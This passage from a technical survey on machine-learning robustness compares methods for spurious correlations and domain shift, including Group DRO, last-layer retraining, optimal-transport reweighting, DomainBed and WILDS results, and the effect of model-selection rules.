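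Idrissi and colleagues then removed two advantages. First, they chose models by average validation accuracy, as a developer without group labels would have to. Second, they allowed only weak regularisation, with no early stopping. The table shows the change in average worst-group accuracy, in points, and the training time.

| Method | No group labels in validation | Weak regularisation | Minutes per epoch |
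|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | −15.6 | −9.4 | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | −19.7 | −9.9 | 74 |
| Weighting classes | −13.1 | −6.5 | 39 |
| Subsampling classes | −24.4 | −8.5 | 19 |
| Weighting groups | −17.2 | −12.0 | 33 |
| Subsampling groups | −10.4 | −1.5 | 5 |
| Group DRO | −14.9 | −10.3 | 39 |

Group labels helped more in the validation set than in the training set. Group DRO with labels only in training averaged 65.6%, while plain training with labels only in validation averaged 73.5%. A developer who has the budget to label a few thousand examples by group should probably label validation examples first.

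Subsampling groups was the only method that hardly needed regularisation, as the 2020 explanation predicts. It also took a small fraction of the time, so Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first. Weighting with early stopping works similarly. One pass of group-balanced sampling over CelebA draws about 40,700 images from each group. This repeats each image of a blond man about 29 times, but covers only about 43% of the 71,629 images of women without blond hair.

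### Methods that need fewer group labels

Labelling every training example by group is expensive, and sometimes nobody knows the groups in advance. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's mistakes as a substitute:

1. Train a model with plain training for a limited number of epochs.
2. List the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second model on a dataset in which each listed example appears $\lambda$ times.

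The method assumes that the first model relies on the spurious feature, so most of the images it misclassifies are exceptions. Suppose it misclassifies 100 of Waterbirds' 240 exceptions and 50 of the other 4,555 images. With $\lambda=50$, exceptions make up 42% of the second training set instead of 5%. Developers must stop training the first model early, because a model that has memorised the training set misclassifies none of it. They have to tune the stopping point and $\lambda$, which still requires group labels in the validation set.

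The measured benefit of Just Train Twice depends on the plain-training score it is compared with. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for it that are 21 points above plain training on Waterbirds and 34 points above on CelebA. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, it scored 0.1 points above plain training on Waterbirds and 4.1 points below on CelebA. It also averaged two points less than weighting the classes, which needs neither group labels in training nor a second model.

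Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, take a different approach. A network trained in the ordinary way may have learned features of both the bird and the background, with a last layer that gives the background too much weight. They therefore freeze everything except the last layer and retrain that layer on a small group-balanced dataset. If $\phi(x)$ is the vector of frozen features, one version of the objective is

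$$\min_w\;\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(w\cdot\phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\gamma\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $|G|$ is the number of groups. Each group counts equally, whatever its size. Only the last layer's parameters change, so a few hundred or thousand group-labelled examples can be enough. Examples that the network has not trained on are preferable, because a network that has memorised its training images gives those images unusually clean features.

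The results vary by dataset. Among the scores that Jo and colleagues list, retraining the last layer on balanced *training* data gave 90.2% on Waterbirds, about the same as Group DRO's 90.6%. On CelebA it gave 80.7%, compared with 89.3% for Group DRO. On CivilComments it gave 58.0%, slightly below plain training.

Developers usually choose a network before they retrain its last layer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProME* that they should choose after retraining, because a network with poor worst-group accuracy may still have good features. They save several versions of a network during training, retrain the last layer of each on group-labelled validation data, and keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy. Their method's worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% across Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access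 to labels. The earlier scores come from other papers with different set-ups, which may explain part of the gap.

One of Wang and colleagues' controlled comparisons is better evidence for comparing networks after retraining. Two ways of training the network gave worst-group accuracies of 69.0% and 78.9% before retraining, but 90.6% and 90.3% afterwards. Selecting before retraining would have favoured the second network because of a difference that retraining removed. Wang and colleagues rank the versions on the same validation data they used to retrain them, so developers who copy the method need a separate test set for the final estimate.

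### Mislabelled examples

Many of these methods treat a high loss as a sign that an example belongs to a neglected group. Mislabelled examples also have high losses, so the methods give them extra weight, whereas the trimmed loss would remove them.

The conflict can be severe when the neglected group is small. If 10% of the training labels in Waterbirds are wrong at random, about 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land are labelled "waterbird". Developers who form the groups from the recorded labels will put these images with the roughly 50 waterbirds on land that still have the correct label. Almost nine in ten images in that group will be mislabelled landbirds, and Group DRO will give the group a large weight because it is hard to fit.

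When the groups are unknown, methods can minimise the average loss over the share $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss, which protects any group that makes up at least that share. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found in *DORO* that such methods performed poorly on large real datasets and that their accuracy was very unstable during training. They identified outliers as one direct cause.

Their remedy discards the examples with the very highest losses before it concentrates on the rest. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes the procedure as filtering out the worst-fitting examples at every parameter update. For a batch of 100 examples, with 5% discarded and $\alpha=20\%$, the steps are:

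1. Sort the examples by their current loss.
2. Ignore the 5 with the highest losses.
3. Update the model on the next 19, which are the worst fifth of the remaining 95.

Zhai and colleagues report that this improved accuracy and stability. Discarded examples can be used again later because the procedure sorts each batch afresh. But like the trimmed loss, the method can discard rare correct examples, such as the exceptions in Waterbirds, if they have the highest losses.

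*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the algorithm is also not guaranteed to converge and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. The algorithm's error bounds can be looser than those of standard robust statistics when there is no distribution shift.

Jo and colleagues avoid the loss altogether. Their method weights training examples by their similarity to a small reference set:

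1. Take the validation images from the rare groups, such as waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, as the reference set.
2. Turn all images into feature vectors with a pretrained network.
3. Within each class, compute the cheapest way to move the training distribution onto the reference distribution. Moving an image costs the squared distance between feature vectors. This is an *optimal transport* problem.
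4. Find each training image's potential $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had slightly more weight.
5. Train once with the weights

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how unequal they are. With $\tau=1$, an image with a potential of −1 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a potential of 1.

The method compares a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" with real waterbirds on land. The background matches but the bird does not, so the image tends to have a high potential and a low weight. On clean Waterbirds data, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for landbirds on land, where 1 means no weighting. The exceptions' share of the total weight rose from 5% to about 36%. Weights also varied within groups. For example, a waterbird in front of a mixture of land and water got more weight than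 one on open water.

The table shows worst-group accuracy after Jo and colleagues changed a share of the training labels at random. The middle row gives results for a method designed for label noise, which corrects labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours and then retrains the last layer.

| Method | Waterbirds, no added noise | Waterbirds, 30% | CelebA, no added noise | CelebA, 30% |
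|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 54.8% |
| Neighbour-based correction | 91.0% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 70.2% |
| Optimal-transport weights | 90.9% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 78.2% |

Without added noise, the new method had no real advantage over Group DRO, except that it did not need group labels in the training set. Its advantage grew with the noise. When 60% of the labels in the rare groups were wrong and all others were correct, it scored 78.3% on Waterbirds. The neighbour-based method fell to 7.5%, since most neighbours of a rare example then had the wrong label too.

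The reference set needs correct class and group labels and examples of every rare group, so the method still requires clean data, but in a much smaller validation set instead of the training set. Jo and colleagues do not address what happens if the validation set lacks a group.

### Shifts within a group

Group DRO assumes that each group looks the same in training and in use. The 56 training images of waterbirds on land may not represent that group well. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) therefore protects against changes in both the shares of the groups and the examples within each group.

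Let $z(x)$ be the features just before the network's last layer. Their method minimises

$$\max_q\;\sum_g q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[\max_{\lVert z'-z(x)\rVert\le\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}}\ell\big(h(z'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$, $h$ is the last layer and $\epsilon$ is a setting. For each example, training first moves the features a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, then updates the group weights and parameters as in Group DRO. Small groups get a wider margin of safety. For the 56 waterbirds on land, the permitted distance is about eight times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

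Jo, Kim and Chae tested the method by changing the smallest group between training and testing. In CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, but all those in the test set did. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. In a set of coloured digits, they rotated the test images of one group by 90 degrees.

| Test | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | Two-level method |
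|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, original | 89.3% | 80.7% | 90.4% |
| CelebA, shifted | 59.8% | 50.3% | 72.1% |
| Waterbirds, shifted | 91.7% | 89.2% | 93.7% |
| Coloured digits, shifted | 65.9% | 28.0% | 71.8% |

Glasses alone lowered Group DRO's accuracy on CelebA by almost 30 points, and the new method recovered about 12 of them. On Waterbirds, Group DRO's accuracy was slightly higher after the shift than the 90.6% it scored on the original data. Jo, Kim and Chae trace this to three landbird species that the original dataset labels "waterbird". After they corrected those labels, Group DRO scored 94.1% on the unshifted data, so the shift did reduce accuracy. The correction raised accuracy by 3.5 points, more than the gap between many of the methods compared on this dataset.

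### Data mixtures for language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they decide how much code, web text or encyclopaedia text to train on. The groups are the sources, so they need no extra labelling. A model pretrained in one pass also never fits all its data, so the group weights continue to affect what it learns.

Applying Group DRO directly would work badly, because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others. Suppose a model's loss per word is 3.5 on chat messages and 1.5 on code, and the lowest losses a model of its size could reach are 3.4 on chat messages and 1.0 on code. Group DRO would keep increasing the weight on chat messages, although the loss on code could fall five times as far.

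*DoReMi* (2023) dealt with this by measuring each source's loss against that of a reference model:

1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture.
2. Train a second small model with Group DRO, using the amount by which its loss on each source exceeds the reference model's.
3. Average the source weights over this training run and use them as sampling probabilities for a large model.

On the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, group weights found with small models made training 2.6 times faster for models 30 times larger. Developers train the large model as usual on a fixed mixture. They can also train many small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts the loss from the proportions, and choose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. Both approaches assume that the best proportions for a small model also suit a large one.

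The source labels may also be too coarse. A worst-case objective over "web text" and "code" does not protect a dialect that makes up a thousandth of the web text. The weights also do not help if an earlier quality filter has removed most of a source.

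## Choosing a model without data from the new domain

Every measure has settings, such as the strength of a colour augmentation, the cut-off of an outlier filter or the penalty that keeps group weights effective. The best way to choose these settings would be to test them on labelled data from the new domain, but developers usually have none.

Suppose a tumour classifier with weak colour augmentation reaches 96% accuracy in the training hospitals and 75% in a new one, while strong augmentation gives 95% and 85%. The weak version scores one point higher on validation patches from the training hospitals, so the developer picks it. The choice lowers accuracy in the new hospital by ten points, but the developer cannot detect this without data from that hospital.

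*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that choosing a model's settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. Like fitting, it requires an assumption about how the new domain relates to the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a training method incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings.

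### Four selection rules

Let $f_h$ be the model trained with settings $h$ on all $D$ training domains, and $f_h^{(-d)}$ the model trained with the same settings but without domain $d$. Let $\text{acc}_d$ be accuracy on validation examples from domain $d$, and $v_d$ that domain's share of the pooled validation set. Each rule picks the settings with the highest score.

| Rule | Score | Assumption |
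|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | $\sum_d v_d\,\text{acc}_d(f_h)$ | The new domain resembles the training domains |
| Leave one domain out | $\frac1D\sum_d \text{acc}_d\big(f_h^{(-d)}\big)$ | The training domains and the new one are random draws from one population of domains |
| Separate validation domain | $\text{acc}_{\text{val}}(f_h)$ | The validation domain differs from the training domains in much the same way as the new one |
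| Test-domain validation (the oracle) | $\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f_h)$ | Labelled examples from the new domain are available |

Training-domain validation needs one training run per candidate. Its theoretical support is a bound by Ben-David and colleagues (2010), which limits the error in a new domain to the error in the training domains plus a measure of how far apart the domains are. The bound is not very informative when the domains are far apart.

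Leaving one domain out requires more training runs. With three training domains and 20 candidates, it takes 60 runs, plus a final run on all three domains with the selected settings. Each of the 60 models trains on only two domains, so the selected settings may not be the best for three. A separate validation domain avoids the extra runs but leaves one fewer domain for training.

The oracle is a research tool that estimates how well a method could do if its developer happened to choose good settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid benchmark, and they allow only one evaluation on the test domain per candidate, with no early stopping. Without these limits, researchers could train on the test domain.

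The rules can lead to different choices of model. Suppose each picture of a digit has one of two labels. The digit's shape indicates the correct label in 75% of pictures in every domain. Its colour indicates the correct label in 90% and 80% of pictures in two equally large training domains, 50% in a validation domain and 10% in the new domain.

| Rule | Score of a classifier using colour | Score of a classifier using shape | Choice |
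|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Leave one domain out | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Separate validation domain | 50% | 75% | Shape |
| Oracle | 10% | 75% | Shape |

More validation pictures from the training domains would not change the choice, because colour predicts the label in both of them.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test framework, to compare methods under the same selection rule. It contains seven image datasets. Two consist of rotated or coloured handwritten digits, and the other five include photographs, sketches and pictures from wildlife cameras. The researchers held out one domain at a time for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

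The table gives average accuracy in the hidden domains for plain training and five of the eight specialised methods.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave one domain out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| mixup between domains | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| Group DRO, with domains as groups | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL (matches the mean and covariance of features across domains) | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
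| MMD (matches feature distributions more fully) | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| IRM (seeks features for which one classifier is best in every domain) | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

No specialised method averaged more than one point above plain training under any model-selection rule. Plain training also beat the best published results on four datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was due to a larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, on the rotated digits, more training data. They note that the older methods might improve with the same changes.

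"Plain training" in DomainBed includes augmentation. On the five image datasets, every method used random crops, mirroring, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale. The results therefore show that matching features across domains, or weighting the domains, added almost nothing to augmentation. They are not evidence against augmentation itself.

The choice of rule mattered more than the choice of method. Plain training averaged 3.2 points lower with leave-one-domain-out validation than with validation on the training domains, but most of this gap came from the coloured digits, where accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. Without that dataset, the averages would be 69.5% for validation on the training domains, 68.7% for leave-one-domain-out and 70.7% for the oracle. Most of the oracle's remaining advantage over validation on the training domains comes from the wildlife pictures, where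 accuracy rose from 47.2% to 52.7%.

The coloured digits also show how an unfair selection rule can make one method look better. With the oracle, IRM scored 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. With training-domain validation, they scored 51.8% and 52.0%. IRM could produce a better model, but training-domain validation did not identify it. Across the seven datasets, comparing IRM under the oracle with plain training under training-domain validation would show an average gain of 2.2 points for IRM. When both methods use the same selection rule, the average differences are +0.3 and −1.0 points.

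Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether some of these tests are realistic. Someone who wants to classify cartoons would do better to label a few cartoons than to train only on photographs. Developers can often label a few examples from the new domain, and Koh and colleagues' experiment with a single slide from the fifth hospital suggests that even a small sample can help a great deal.

### Shifts between hospitals

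WILDS, whose shifts come from real applications, led to a similar conclusion. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) summarises the early WILDS results on seven datasets. Koh and colleagues had found that neither CORAL nor IRM improved on plain training on any of the seven, and that both were more than ten points worse on Camelyon17.

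A separate validation domain can help rank candidate models but still give a poor estimate of accuracy in other domains. On Camelyon17, accuracy with plain training was almost 15 points higher at the validation hospital than at the test hospital.

Zhang and colleagues compared plain training with seven specialised methods on records from intensive care units in four regions and on chest X-rays from four sites. They selected models first using validation data from the training domains, and separately using data from a validation domain. On the X-rays, no specialised method consistently improved significantly on plain training.

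They also created artificial shifts. In one, they gave the model an extra feature that was a copy of the correct label with some entries flipped. In the version with the strongest spurious correlation, the copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training domains, for 50% in the validation domain and for 90% in the test domain. Some specialised methods did slightly better than plain training on the intensive-care data, but only when the spurious correlation was strong. When the researchers varied how common the outcome was among men and women, no method produced a fairer model than plain training without losing overall performance.

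The validation domain in these experiments is unusually helpful because the misleading feature, such as colour in the digit example, doesn't help predict the label there, so a model that relies on it gets a low score. Developers can look for such a domain if they suspect a particular shortcut, but if they don't know what the shortcut is, they can't tell whether it fails in their validation domain.

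### New features and changed correlations

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, offer a partial explanation for why specialised methods so often fail to beat plain training. They distinguish two shifts in features $z$ that do not determine the label. In a *diversity shift*, some values of $z$ occur in only one of the two domains. In a *correlation shift*, the values occur in both, but their relation to the label changes. If $p$ is the training distribution and $q$ the new one, the two amounts are

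$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

where $\mathcal S$ contains the values found in only one domain and $\mathcal T$ those found in both. Both amounts lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose half of all digits are red and half green in both domains. In training, 90% of red digits and 10% of green ones belong to the first class, and in the new domain the percentages are reversed. There are no new colours, so $D_{\text{div}}=0$, while $D_{\text{cor}}=0.8$. If every digit in the new domain were blue instead, $D_{\text{div}}$ would be 1 and $D_{\text{cor}}$ would be 0.

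Ye and colleagues estimate the amounts for real images by training a network to tell the two domains apart and comparing the distributions of its features. Most of the datasets they measured had mainly one kind of shift. The method needs labelled examples from both domains, so it is useful for describing a benchmark, but a developer can't use it to predict the kind of shift in an unobserved domain.

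They then compared 15 specialised methods with plain training on four datasets with mainly diversity shift. They used training-domain validation on three datasets and a separate validation domain on the fourth, Camelyon17. Only RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most, had a higher average than plain training (71.1% against 70.5%). Group DRO averaged 68.9% and mixup 69.4%.

On Camelyon17, plain training reached 94.7% in these experiments, and the 15 other methods ranged from 91.2% to 95.5%. Koh and colleagues' earlier networks reached 70.3% with plain training. The difference between the two set-ups is much larger than the difference between any two training methods in the newer one.

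Ye and colleagues report that most methods beat plain training on at most one of the two kinds of shift. Their evidence on correlation shift is harder to use, because they chose models for coloured digits and CelebA with the oracle, which relies on test-domain data. A method that wins on these datasets can produce a better model, but a developer without test-domain data might not have chosen that model.

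### Stronger networks and newer methods

Recent methods have done somewhat better on DomainBed. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports results on four of its datasets, with training-domain validation and three random seeds.

| Network | Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Plain | 59.8% |
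| ResNet-50 | CORAL | 58.1% |
| ResNet-50 | SAGM, which looks for flat minima | 61.9% |
| DeiT-S, a small transformer | Plain | 61.9% |
| DeiT-S | GMoE, an earlier mixture of experts | 64.2% |
| DeiT-S | Nguyen and colleagues' method | 66.2% |

Switching to the transformer raised the average accuracy of plain training by 2.1 points, as much as the best specialised method gained on ResNet-50. However, it lowered accuracy on wildlife pictures from 47.2% to 42.0%.

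Nguyen and colleagues argue that methods such as CORAL make features too similar across domains. If features must behave the same way in every domain, a feature that is useful in only three out of five is lost. Their method divides the last part of the network into six small subnetworks, called experts. A router sets how much each expert contributes to a prediction, and training aligns the features of a class only across the domains that an expert serves.

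The gain of 4.3 points over plain training is large by DomainBed's standards, but part of it comes from the architecture. Accuracy on PACS was 86.2% with the ordinary transformer, 89.1% with experts but no alignment, and 90.9% with the full method. Training also took about 12 times as long as plain training of a ResNet-50. Nguyen and colleagues tested their own proposal, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

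One of their side experiments shows how much a single setting can matter. On digits with varying colours and rotations, they increased the number of training domains while keeping the total amount of data fixed. At the largest number of domains, CORAL scored 69.4% with a weak alignment penalty and 59.8% with a penalty 500 times as strong.

### Accuracy inside and outside the training domains

Training-domain validation works if the candidates that do best in the training domains also do best in the new one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this is often true. They compared many kinds of model on several image datasets, including satellite and wildlife images from WILDS. After a standard transformation, the accuracies lay close to a straight line:

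$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{train}})+b$$

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{train}}$ is accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, with $a=1$ and $b=-0.5$, models with 90% and 95% accuracy in the training domains would reach about 78% and 87% in the new domain. Recht and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on their new ImageNet test set.

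The relation was weaker on some artificial corruptions and on Camelyon17. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, went further and showed that the line can slope downwards on real data. The digit example shows how this happens. Suppose a classifier follows colour for a share $w$ of pictures, chosen at random, and shape for the rest. Its accuracies are

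$$\text{acc}_{\text{train}}=75+10w, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{new}}=75-65w$$

in per cent. Each point gained in the training domains costs 6.5 points in the new one, and training-domain validation picks the worst candidate.

Teney and colleagues also explain why earlier studies could have missed such cases. If researchers compare only models produced by standard training, and keep those with the highest accuracy in the training domains, they may never see models that are less accurate there but perform better elsewhere.

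Even an upward-sloping line may not help a developer much. It describes models that range from poor to excellent, but a developer usually chooses among good candidates whose scores are within a point or two of each other. If the line predicts a one-point difference in the new domain and models scatter around it by three points, the validation score is a weak guide to which candidate is better.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a shift can reveal whether a model relies on spurious correlations. It proves that under those conditions, accuracy inside and outside the training domains should not have a strong positive correlation, yet most popular benchmarks show one. On those benchmarks, a method that removes a spurious correlation could therefore score no better than plain training,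 because the shift never makes the spurious feature harmful enough.

DomainBed's averages are therefore good evidence that specialised methods don't help much when style or location changes, but weaker evidence about domains where a shortcut stops working.

### A test with strong shortcuts and few exceptions

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) study shortcuts that stop working. They tested correction methods on small datasets where the spurious correlation is very strong and also appears in the validation set, a situation that a developer with scarce medical data might face.

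Four of their tasks use 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation:

- **Squares.** The class depends on the brightness of a small square, while the brightness of the background is the shortcut.
- **Smiling.** The model has to recognise smiling celebrities, and the shortcut is the opacity of an added watermark.
- **Blond hair.** The shortcut is the person's gender.
- **Camelyon17.** The images come from two hospitals, and the shortcut is the colour of the slide.

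Each task has two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut agrees with the class in 98% of images, so two groups are rare. In the asymmetric version, only one group is rare. Each rare group has eight training images and two validation images. The ninth dataset, Follicles, has 1,507 images of ovarian follicles. Larger follicles tend to be more mature, which is a natural and less extreme correlation.

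Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 from scratch on each dataset, then tried to correct each network with five methods. Two, Group DRO and retraining the last layer on group-balanced data, are established baselines. The other three use ideas from research on explaining a network's decisions.

*Projection* (P-ClArC) finds the direction $v$ in the network's features that corresponds to the shortcut, then replaces each image's component in that direction by a constant:

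$$a'=(I-vv^\top)\,a+vv^\top z$$

Here $a$ is the feature vector, $v$ has length 1, and $z$ is the average feature vector of images without the shortcut. If $v=(1,0)$ and $z=(1,3)$, a feature vector of (5, 2) becomes (1, 2). Later layers no longer receive variation along $v$.

The *gradient penalty* (RR-ClArC) keeps the features but adds a term to the loss that grows when the prediction responds to movement along $v$.

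*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) adds training images where the model uses the shortcut:

1. Train an image generator on the same biased training data.
2. Use it to make small changes to each image until the classifier changes its prediction.
3. Ask a teacher, either a human expert or another model, whether the altered image really belongs to the other class.
4. If it doesn't, add it to the data with its original label. For example, an unsmiling face that the classifier calls "smiling" after its watermark becomes bolder goes in as "not smiling".
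5. Fine-tune the classifier's last layer on the enlarged dataset.

The table gives each network's test accuracy before correction and the change in percentage points that each method produced. This accuracy is the average over the four groups, with each group weighted equally. The first four methods used the true group labels. The changes and the last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

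| Dataset | Before correction | Last layer | Group DRO | Projection | Gradient penalty | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
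| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5% | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |
| Average | 64.7% | +4.2 | +6.6 | +10.6 | +14.3 | +19.4 |
| Average of worst-group accuracy | 22.3% | +13.6 | +26.1 | +25.7 | +38.3 | +41.2 |

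CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but the highest worst-group accuracy on only four. On asymmetric Camelyon17 it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

Bender is also first author on the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, and he and Delzer both co-authored a 2025 paper on it. The comparison is therefore not an independent test of CFKD, the winning method, although they report its failure openly.

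More importantly, the set-up also favours CFKD because the teacher was a model that Delzer and Bender had trained on a version of the data with equal groups. CFKD could therefore use the teacher's knowledge of the rare groups, which the other methods had to learn about from eight images each. A human teacher would have to judge about 4,000 altered images for a dataset of 1,000, since the procedure makes four from each. The result shows that good answers about generated exceptions are valuable, but not that CFKD makes better use of the same information.

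Both baselines were tested in unfavourable conditions. Last-layer retraining works best with examples the network has not seen, but here it had to reuse training images, usually only 32 of them. The network had mostly memorised these, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. Last-layer retraining gained ten points on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network still misclassified some of them. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that had already learned the shortcut.

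### Two validation images per group

The study's evidence on model selection depends less on these handicaps. Before any correction, the symmetric Squares network scored 97.5% on the validation set and 51.1% on a test set with equal groups. Average validation accuracy did not reveal the problem, because 98% of the validation images fit the shortcut.

Delzer and Bender therefore chose most corrected models by average group accuracy on the validation set. When a rare group has two images, the result for one image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over four groups by 12.5. In a group of 98, the result for one image changes the average by about a quarter of a point.

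Scores this coarse depend heavily on chance. If a model is right on half of all cases in both rare groups and its errors are independent, it classifies all four rare validation images correctly with probability $0.5^4$, or 1 in 16. The search for the projection method covered 13 layers, two classes and two ways of estimating the direction, so at least 52 combinations. If all of them were this poor, about three would still look perfect on the rare groups. Even a model that is right on 90% of rare cases would get at least one of the four images wrong about a third of the time.

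Several results show the effect. On asymmetric Blond, the projection method scored best in validation at layer 1 but best in the test at layer 6. On Follicles, which has more validation images, the chosen model reached 76.6% in the test, while a rejected model that differed only in how it estimated the direction reached 81.1%. On symmetric Squares, the gradient penalty scored 79.6% with the true group labels and 86.8% with almost identical automatic labels.

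Automatic labels often made results worse. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups with SpRAy, which clusters images by the features the network used. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. On Camelyon17 it sometimes grouped images by a black bar at the edge instead of by hospital. On symmetric Smiling, the gradient penalty's score fell from 68.7% to 57.0% with these labels. One of its 20 highest-ranked candidates would have done about as well as the model chosen with true labels, but it was not selected because the validation images were mislabelled.

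Methods with few settings are less affected, because with fewer candidates it is less likely that one scores well by chance. Delzer and Bender think this helps explain why Group DRO's results were fairly steady. Developers with few examples of rare cases should therefore compare a handful of candidates chosen in advance instead of searching a large grid.

They should also count the validation examples in the rarest group before relying on its score. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is about 28 percentage points with two examples, 6 with 50 and 2.5 with 250. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels help most in the validation set, but this benefit depends on having enough examples to label.

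### Gains over plain training under a fair rule

A fair comparison uses the same network, search over settings and selection rule for plain training as for the measure being tested, and chooses settings and models without data from the test domain. This table lists the measures whose tests come closest to that standard, whether they succeeded or failed.

| Measure | Kind of shift | Selection rule | Change from plain training |
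|---|---|---|---|
| mixup between domains, DomainBed | New domains | Training-domain validation | +0.1 points |
| Group DRO over domains, DomainBed | New domains | Training-domain validation | −1.5 points |
| SAGM, in Nguyen and colleagues' table | New domains | Training-domain validation | +2.1 points |
| Group DRO over known groups, Idrissi and colleagues | New proportions | Worst-group validation accuracy | +7.0 points |
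| Discarding data to balance known groups, Idrissi and colleagues | New proportions | Worst-group validation accuracy | +5.3 points |

The first three rows show average accuracy and the last two show worst-group accuracy, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable. Still, weighting clearly helps when developers know the groups and the test data contain the same ones, but not when the test data come from a new domain. Even if developers chose both models by average validation accuracy, balancing the groups would beat plain training by 10.5 points in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments.

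Delzer and Bender's gains of 4 to 19 points do not belong in the table. They chose the uncorrected networks by average validation accuracy and most of the corrected ones by average group accuracy, so part of the gain may come from the change in selection rule.

Targeted augmentation gives the largest gains in new domains, between 6 and 25 points on Gao and colleagues' three datasets. Switching from training-domain validation to oracle selection changed plain training's results by at most 5.5 points on DomainBed's picture datasets, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the gains on tissue slides and bird calls. The gain on wildlife pictures is close enough to 5.5 points that the selection rule could matter. With a strong pretrained network, whose training data may already include similar images, the gain on slides shrank to about one point.

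None of these comparisons includes outlier removal or importance weighting for a known target. Developers who want to use either method have to compare it with plain training on their own data, using a selection rule they set before seeing the results.

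## Test domains that pretraining has already covered

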